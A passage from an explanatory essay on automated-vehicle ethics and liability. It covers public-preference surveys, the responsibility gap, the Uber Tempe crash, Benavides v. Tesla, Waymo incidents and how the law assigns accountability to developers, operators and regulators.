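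The differences between groups are harder to use. Participants answering as outsiders thought it nearly six times as bad to mistake a person for road as those answering as passengers did, yet their costs made the software miss more people. The reason is that they also gave higher costs to false alarms, and only the ratio between costs matters. The software reports a person when the probability that one is there exceeds this threshold:

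threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed person)

Suppose one group sets these costs at 1,000 and 100,000, and a more worried group sets them at 10,000 and 600,000. The thresholds are then 1.0 and 1.6 per cent, so the more worried group gets the less cautious software. Nobody could be expected to notice this while moving a slider. One participant wrote of struggling "to empathize with an AI", and others got a sense of the scale only as the survey went on. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor oppose using these costs in vehicles.

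Training on people's choices can also go wrong. Helou and colleagues trained several models on people's answers to their driving videos. One model agreed with the crowd's overall verdict on 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 84 per cent for the median participant. But in a scene where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, 29 of 34 people preferred that it hit the vehicle, while that model and one other chose hitting the pedestrian. The experts' rulebook matched the majority because it ranked avoiding pedestrians first. High average agreement with the public therefore doesn't show that software follows the preferences people care about most.

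### From preference to authority

The argument for making public preferences binding can be set out in four steps:

1. Technical knowledge can't settle how a vehicle should share risk between, for example, its passengers and a cyclist.
2. The people exposed to the risk should therefore decide.
3. Surveys and workshops reveal what they would decide.
4. The results should therefore set the standard.

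The first two steps are persuasive, and they also support leaving the choice to elected legislators. The third holds only if people's answers are stable and informed. The fourth also requires a fair way to combine the answers and some protection for people who bear much of the risk but are outnumbered.

People's answers aren't very stable. In Chan and colleagues' survey, the weight participants gave to missing a person changed nearly sixfold depending on the point of view they were randomly assigned, although it gave them no new information about the street. If such answers were binding, whoever wrote the survey's instructions could change the standard. The shift in the British workshops is less troubling, because participants had learned something between their first and later answers. Someone who wants the public to decide can reasonably say that we should count people's considered views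 and ignore their first reactions. But considered views depend partly on what the organisers chose to show people.

Without such help, many people lack basic facts. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92 per cent of people surveyed underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. DG Cities, a research company, also helped to run the government's workshops.

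People accept election results as binding even though voters are often badly informed too. Elections differ from surveys because voters choose representatives, who can take advice, correct mistakes and lose their seats if they don't, while a survey participant sets a number once and is never held accountable for it.

### Counting the answers

Suppose ten people rate how bad it is to miss a pedestrian on the scale from 1 to 1,000,000. Nine choose 100 and one chooses 1,000,000. There are several ordinary ways to combine their answers:

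| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 100 |
| Average of the powers of ten | About 250 |
| Ordinary average | 100,090 |

One person who gives an extreme answer can almost completely control an ordinary average, while the median ignores how strongly that person feels. Statisticians can explain these effects but can't determine which result is fair. So even when a standard comes directly from a survey, someone other than the public has chosen how to combine the answers, and somebody has to be accountable for that choice.

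A vote avoids this problem but can be unfair to people who are outnumbered. In the earlier cyclist example, the narrower gap of 1.5 metres benefited anyone who was the cyclist in fewer than one in six encounters, at the expense of people who cycle more. If most voters cycled that little and voted in their own interest, they would choose the narrower gap. They might vote more generously, since Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of sacrifices they didn't want to make themselves, but a cyclist's safety shouldn't depend on drivers' generosity.

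Studies of public preference can exclude people through their choice of participants. Helou and colleagues accepted only people who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. That requirement makes sense for judging driving technique, but it means that experienced drivers decided how much room a pedestrian needs. Most surveys also exclude children, who cross roads too.

The British workshops did better, because 39 of the 84 participants were non-drivers and the researchers reported their views separately. In most of the drivers' groups, the majority thought most people on the road were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester non-drivers' group did. A single average would have hidden that difference. Organisers could also reserve places for cyclists and publish their answers separately, although somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

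Legal limits can protect minorities more reliably than public preferences can. Germany's minimum passing distances and its ban on weighing personal characteristics apply regardless of survey results. Within such limits, public preferences could reasonably decide questions of road etiquette where nearly everyone agrees and safety is little affected, such as how far a car should move over for people standing on the pavement. Regulators would first need to ask pedestrians as well as drivers.

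Decisions about who bears serious risk should stay with officials the public can remove. The workshop participants similarly saw setting the benchmark as the government's job, and none suggested leaving it to private companies. When asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit, and 16 chose collision and injury figures from real roads.

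## Who answers when the vehicle causes harm

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. It is easy to confuse with other questions that come up after a crash. Suppose an automated car is passing a cyclist in town when she swerves round a pothole, and the car breaks her leg:

| Idea | Question about the collision |
|---|---|
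| Causation | Would she have been hurt if the car had left more room? |
| Moral blame | Did somebody know, or have good reason to know, that the gap was too small? |
| Criminal guilt | Did a person or a company commit an offence? |
| Duty to compensate | Who pays for her treatment and lost wages? |
| Accountability | Who has to explain the gap, and change it if the reason was bad? |

The answers can point to different parties. The pothole helped cause the injury but can't be blamed for it. An insurer may owe the cyclist money despite having done nothing wrong. A company that pays her under a confidential settlement has compensated her without explaining why its cars pass so close.

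### What an investigator could establish

Suppose the car recorded a gap of 1.5 metres, the legal minimum in a German town. If the planner followed a fixed rule, the investigator can compare the recorded gap with the rule and find that the car complied. The investigator can then ask who chose 1.5 metres and whether they had a reason to leave more. But the log records only the gap that the car measured. If the sensors overstated it by 30 centimetres, the log would show compliance even though the real gap was too small, and only other evidence, such as a witness's video, could reveal the mistake.

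If the planner optimised, the investigator needs its weights, its predictions and the options it rejected. On the injury figures used earlier, 1.5 metres is the best gap only if the cyclist's risk counts for less than a fifth of the passenger's. A developer that chose such a weight would have to defend it. If the weight was fair, the planner probably underestimated the danger, but a single swerve can't prove that. If the software put the chance of a swerve at 1 in 100,000, a fleet that passes 10 million cyclists should record about 100 swerves. If it recorded 300, the estimate was too low, so the investigator needs data from the whole fleet as well as from the crash.

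A learned planner may have no explicit weight for an investigator to read. The investigator can still replay the recorded scene through the same version of the software and change one thing at a time, for example by removing the lorry on the other side. If the planner keeps leaving cyclists 1.5 metres across thousands of replays, it is driving as though their risk hardly counts, whatever its developer intended. This works only if the developer has kept that version and the sensor data. To explain why training produced the behaviour, the investigator would also need to know which drivers the company recorded, what it rewarded and who approved the release.

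A regulator could also judge the recorded path against a rulebook, but that would measure what happened and not the risk the car took.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that for certain harms there is nobody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias made the argument about learning machines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow made a similar one about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to a car, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

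1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it well enough.
2. The developer of a machine that learns can't foresee everything it will do, and its user can't control it.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

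Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

Sven Nyholm replied in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that this treats the machine as if it acted alone. An automated car pursues goals set by people, who supervise it and can stop it or rewrite its software. Nyholm sees its driving as a collaboration in which humans are the senior partners, and looks for responsibility among them. With a driverless taxi, that points much more to the company that monitors and updates the fleet than to the passenger.

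Nyholm's reply is a strong objection to the second premise. A developer can't foresee each manoeuvre, but it can measure how often its vehicles pass too close and withdraw them if the rate is too high. Its responsibility also grows with what it knows. Waymo may not have foreseen that a software release would send its taxis past stopped school buses, but it could have foreseen further violations after the first reports.

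The reply doesn't show that someone always deserves blame, because a developer could test carefully and still release a fault that no reasonable test would have found. A well-made brake can also fail without anyone being to blame, and the law can still require somebody to pay, explain the failure and repair it. If somebody is accountable in this way, it matters much less that nobody deserves blame.

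### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, the blame will fall on the human nearest to it, who had only limited control, rather than on the technology or the company behind it. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts stressed the errors of the operators and pilots.

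### The death in Tempe

Both arguments can be tested on a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. An Uber operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

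| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The class changes repeatedly between "other" and vehicle, then to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second |
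| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alert sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't warn the operator when the wait began. Uber wanted the wait to prevent violent braking for false alarms. If the car couldn't avoid a collision within those limits after the wait, the software didn't brake hard to make the crash less severe.

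The recorded speeds and distances allow a rough estimate of how much each choice mattered. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away, and immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But if the braking had built up no faster than Uber's limit allowed, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second wait would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit.

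The Herzberg case does not fit the responsibility gap well. The software may have classified Herzberg in ways nobody foresaw, but people chose to have it discard her past positions and delay braking, and to rely on the operator. Investigators could identify and criticise those decisions. Several set fixed conditions of the kind a rule-based design uses, which shows that a rule can be easy to read and still be bad.

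Vasquez had some control too. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and kept looking down for 5 seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Other contributing factors were Herzberg crossing the road while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

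Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). But a county attorney had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to a letter quoted in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

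Vasquez shared the blame, but criminal law still treated her as a crumple zone. It punished only her, the person closest to the crash, although Uber had made her the main protection against the failures it expected in its software. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anybody in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That is a fair point about the alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact, but a weaker one about the whole drive, because her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. Remote staff, such as the agent who misinformed the Waymo taxi in Austin, could be blamed in the same way.

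The NTSB's report is the fullest explanation of the crash, but the agency doesn't assign fault, and US law forbids the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. These limits may help investigators get honest answers, but a family that sues has to prove much of the same case again.

### British, Californian and European law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who will answer for harm. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Regulators can fine either company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw its permission. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

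A person who sits at the controls while the vehicle drives itself is a "user-in-charge". Once the Act is fully in force, she can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives, but she remains responsible for other duties, such as insurance. Her immunity ends if the vehicle signals her to take over and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. A short deadline would again leave her to blame for harm she had little chance to prevent, so the Act requires the vehicle to give her enough time and to cope safely if she fails to respond.

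Under an earlier act, from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim of an accident caused by an automated vehicle driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim can therefore be compensated before fault is settled, and doesn't have to prove what was wrong with the vehicle's software.

California has dealt with the smaller problem of what police can do when a car breaks a traffic rule and has no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, an officer who sees this happen has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. The notice carries no fine of its own, so its effect depends on how the department responds. A single notice is little evidence of a fault in the software, but fifty for the same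 manoeuvre would point to one.

Federal regulators can also demand an explanation without first proving negligence. In a recall query reported by Claims Journal, NHTSA is reviewing Waymo's remedy for its vehicles passing school buses.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

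Proving a defect in a learned planner could be very hard, so the Directive shifts some of the burden. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. An opaque planner may therefore weaken a developer's defence if the developer failed to keep the records needed for a replay. In most countries, the developer can still escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

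### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict concerns driver assistance, not an automated vehicle. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the parked vehicle. McGee testified that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle, according to Mint's *Blow to Elon Musk as US court refuses to scrap $243 million*.

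In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* gives the amounts:

| | Tesla must pay |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The jury valued the losses at $129 million, and Tesla owes about a third of that in compensation. Tesla alone must also pay the punitive damages, which are meant to deter, so it owes nearly three-quarters of the $329 million total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

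The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed, so the award is not final. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the appeal court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

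Benavides shows that a distracted driver doesn't have to bear all the responsibility for a crash. Unlike the prosecution in Tempe, the civil trial let the jury divide responsibility between the driver, McGee, and Tesla. The case is a weaker guide to automated vehicles, because much of the argument was about what McGee should have been doing and what Tesla had led him to believe. The jury assigned McGee 67 per cent of the responsibility, and a driverless taxi has no driver to bear that share.

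### Would a good human driver have done better?

After a crash, a developer may argue that even a good human driver would have hit the victim. Waymo made this defence when one of its taxis struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The company said that she ran out from behind a tall SUV, and that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that her injuries were minor.

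If Waymo's figures are right, the taxi's quick response made a large difference, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The model has been peer-reviewed, but it is Waymo's own.

The comparison also starts when the child appears, so it assumes that a good driver would have been travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier because there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. With the same braking over the same distance, a taxi approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. An attentive human who braked equally hard, but started as late as Waymo's figures imply, would have needed to approach at about 12 mph to stop in time. Investigators could measure whether careful drivers go that slowly outside this school.

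NHTSA appears to have seen the same issue. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the agency's investigation covers the vehicle's "intended behavior in school zones", including its speed. The operator's decision whether to run taxis in those zones at drop-off time also matters. School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving.

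The NTSB also reported in its preliminary findings that the child got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between her car and the one in front. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open in March, and neither agency seems to have published a final finding on whether a human driver would have done better.

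Even if the defence succeeds, it mainly addresses blame, because it is hard to call a vehicle careless for failing to do what no careful driver could have done. The developer should still have to explain the vehicle's approach speed, and people may be entitled to expect more from a car with sensors that outperform human eyes. A good average record also doesn't excuse a failure that an ordinary driver would have avoided, such as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Approval tests use the careful and competent driver to judge the vehicle as a whole, so passing one doesn't establish what went wrong in a particular crash.

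### A model of the standard of care

A stricter standard for automated vehicles would affect human drivers too. Di and colleagues model this as a three-level game. First, the lawmaker chooses how much care the law expects of automated vehicles and of human drivers. One manufacturer then decides how good to make its sensors, weighing their price against its share of the cost of crashes. Finally, human drivers decide how careful to be.

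When an automated vehicle and a human driver collide, the law divides the loss according to how each one's care compares with the standard:

vehicle's share = (vehicle's standard ÷ vehicle's care) ÷ (vehicle's standard ÷ vehicle's care + driver's standard ÷ driver's care)

As an example, take a vehicle that is twice as careful as the driver it collides with:

| Driver's standard ÷ vehicle's standard | Stricter on | Vehicle's share of the loss |
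|---|---|---|
| 5 | Human drivers | 9% |
| 1 | Neither | 33% |
| 0.5 | Automated vehicles | 50% |
| 0.2 | Automated vehicles | 71% |

With equal standards, the manufacturer buys better sensors as automated vehicles' share of traffic grows, until that share reaches about 70 per cent. Human drivers respond by taking less care around these vehicles, because the vehicles are more likely to prevent a crash. Economists call this moral hazard. It offsets some of the safety gain, but the total crash rate still falls.

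In the model, the lawmaker does best by setting a stricter standard for human drivers than for automated vehicles until automated vehicles pass half of traffic, and then by making the standard for automated vehicles the stricter one.

The halfway point is not a reliable forecast. Di and colleagues chose their numbers partly to ensure that the game had a single solution. The model leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, reduces the manufacturer's care to the quality of its sensors, and assumes that drivers can always tell which vehicles are automated. The lawmaker's cost function gives a weight of 0.16 to the cost of taking care and 0.84 to crash losses. While automated vehicles are in the minority, the rule that minimizes this function leads to slightly more crashes than equal standards would, because it saves money on precautions. A lawmaker who cared only about injuries would therefore choose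 a different rule.

The model bears on a dispute in the Tesla appeal over how liability affects innovation, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

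In one version of the game, people buy fewer automated vehicles when crashes are more costly. In that version, automated vehicles take 36 per cent of the market when the ratio is 0.2, which is very strict on the manufacturer, and 28 per cent when it is 5. Strict liability can therefore help a new technology if it increases public trust. But that result follows from the assumption about buyers, and Di and colleagues also warn that a very strict rule could halt development at an early stage. The model doesn't include punitive damages, which make up most of what Tesla is contesting.

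### When the developer followed an official standard

If a public authority chose the setting that led to the injury, the developer may ask why it should pay. The developer's liability should depend on whether the authority set a minimum or required that exact setting.

Germany's 1.5 metres is a minimum, so a developer whose car leaves exactly that much room could have chosen 2 metres. Obeying the rule shouldn't excuse the developer if it knew the wider gap was safer. If a regulator instead required every car to give the cyclist and the passenger equal weight, the gap in the earlier example would have to be 1.75 metres. The developer couldn't legally leave 2 metres, and a cyclist who objected to the weighting would have a complaint against the regulator. If the car hit her because its sensors misjudged the distance, her complaint would still be against the developer.

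The EU Directive similarly exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. Under US federal statute, by contrast, meeting a vehicle safety standard doesn't exempt a company from common-law liability, although a standard can sometimes override a conflicting state claim. In any case, no federal standard specifies how an automated vehicle should drive.

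A better model for an excuse comes from the law on military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't. The duty to warn would be especially useful for automated vehicles, because the developer usually knows more than the regulator about how a setting works in traffic. Without that duty, a company could help write a lenient standard and then use it to avoid liability.

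Excusing the developer creates a new problem, because governments are hard to sue. In *Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the US government was immune from claims over how its aviation regulator had certified aircraft. A cyclist injured because of a badly chosen official weight could be left without compensation. Parliament's insurer-first system would prevent that in Britain. Another option is a compensation fund. The US has one for people injured by certain vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose, and a small charge per mile could pay for a similar fund for automated vehicles.

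A fund can compensate people who are injured, but it doesn't explain why they were harmed. A regulator that fixes a weight should therefore publish its reasons and the injuries it expects, then compare those expectations with what happens on the road. Ministers, unlike the developer's engineers, answer to voters and can lose their jobs over a bad standard, but voters can hold them accountable only if they know what the standard was.

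Operators and owners can also be specifiers, and they should share liability for choices they made with enough information to see the danger. An operator that keeps sending taxis past a school at drop-off time after repeated warnings meets that test. An owner who picks a profile called Hurry mostly does not meet it, because the developer decided how fast the car would drive in that profile and didn't tell her the speed.
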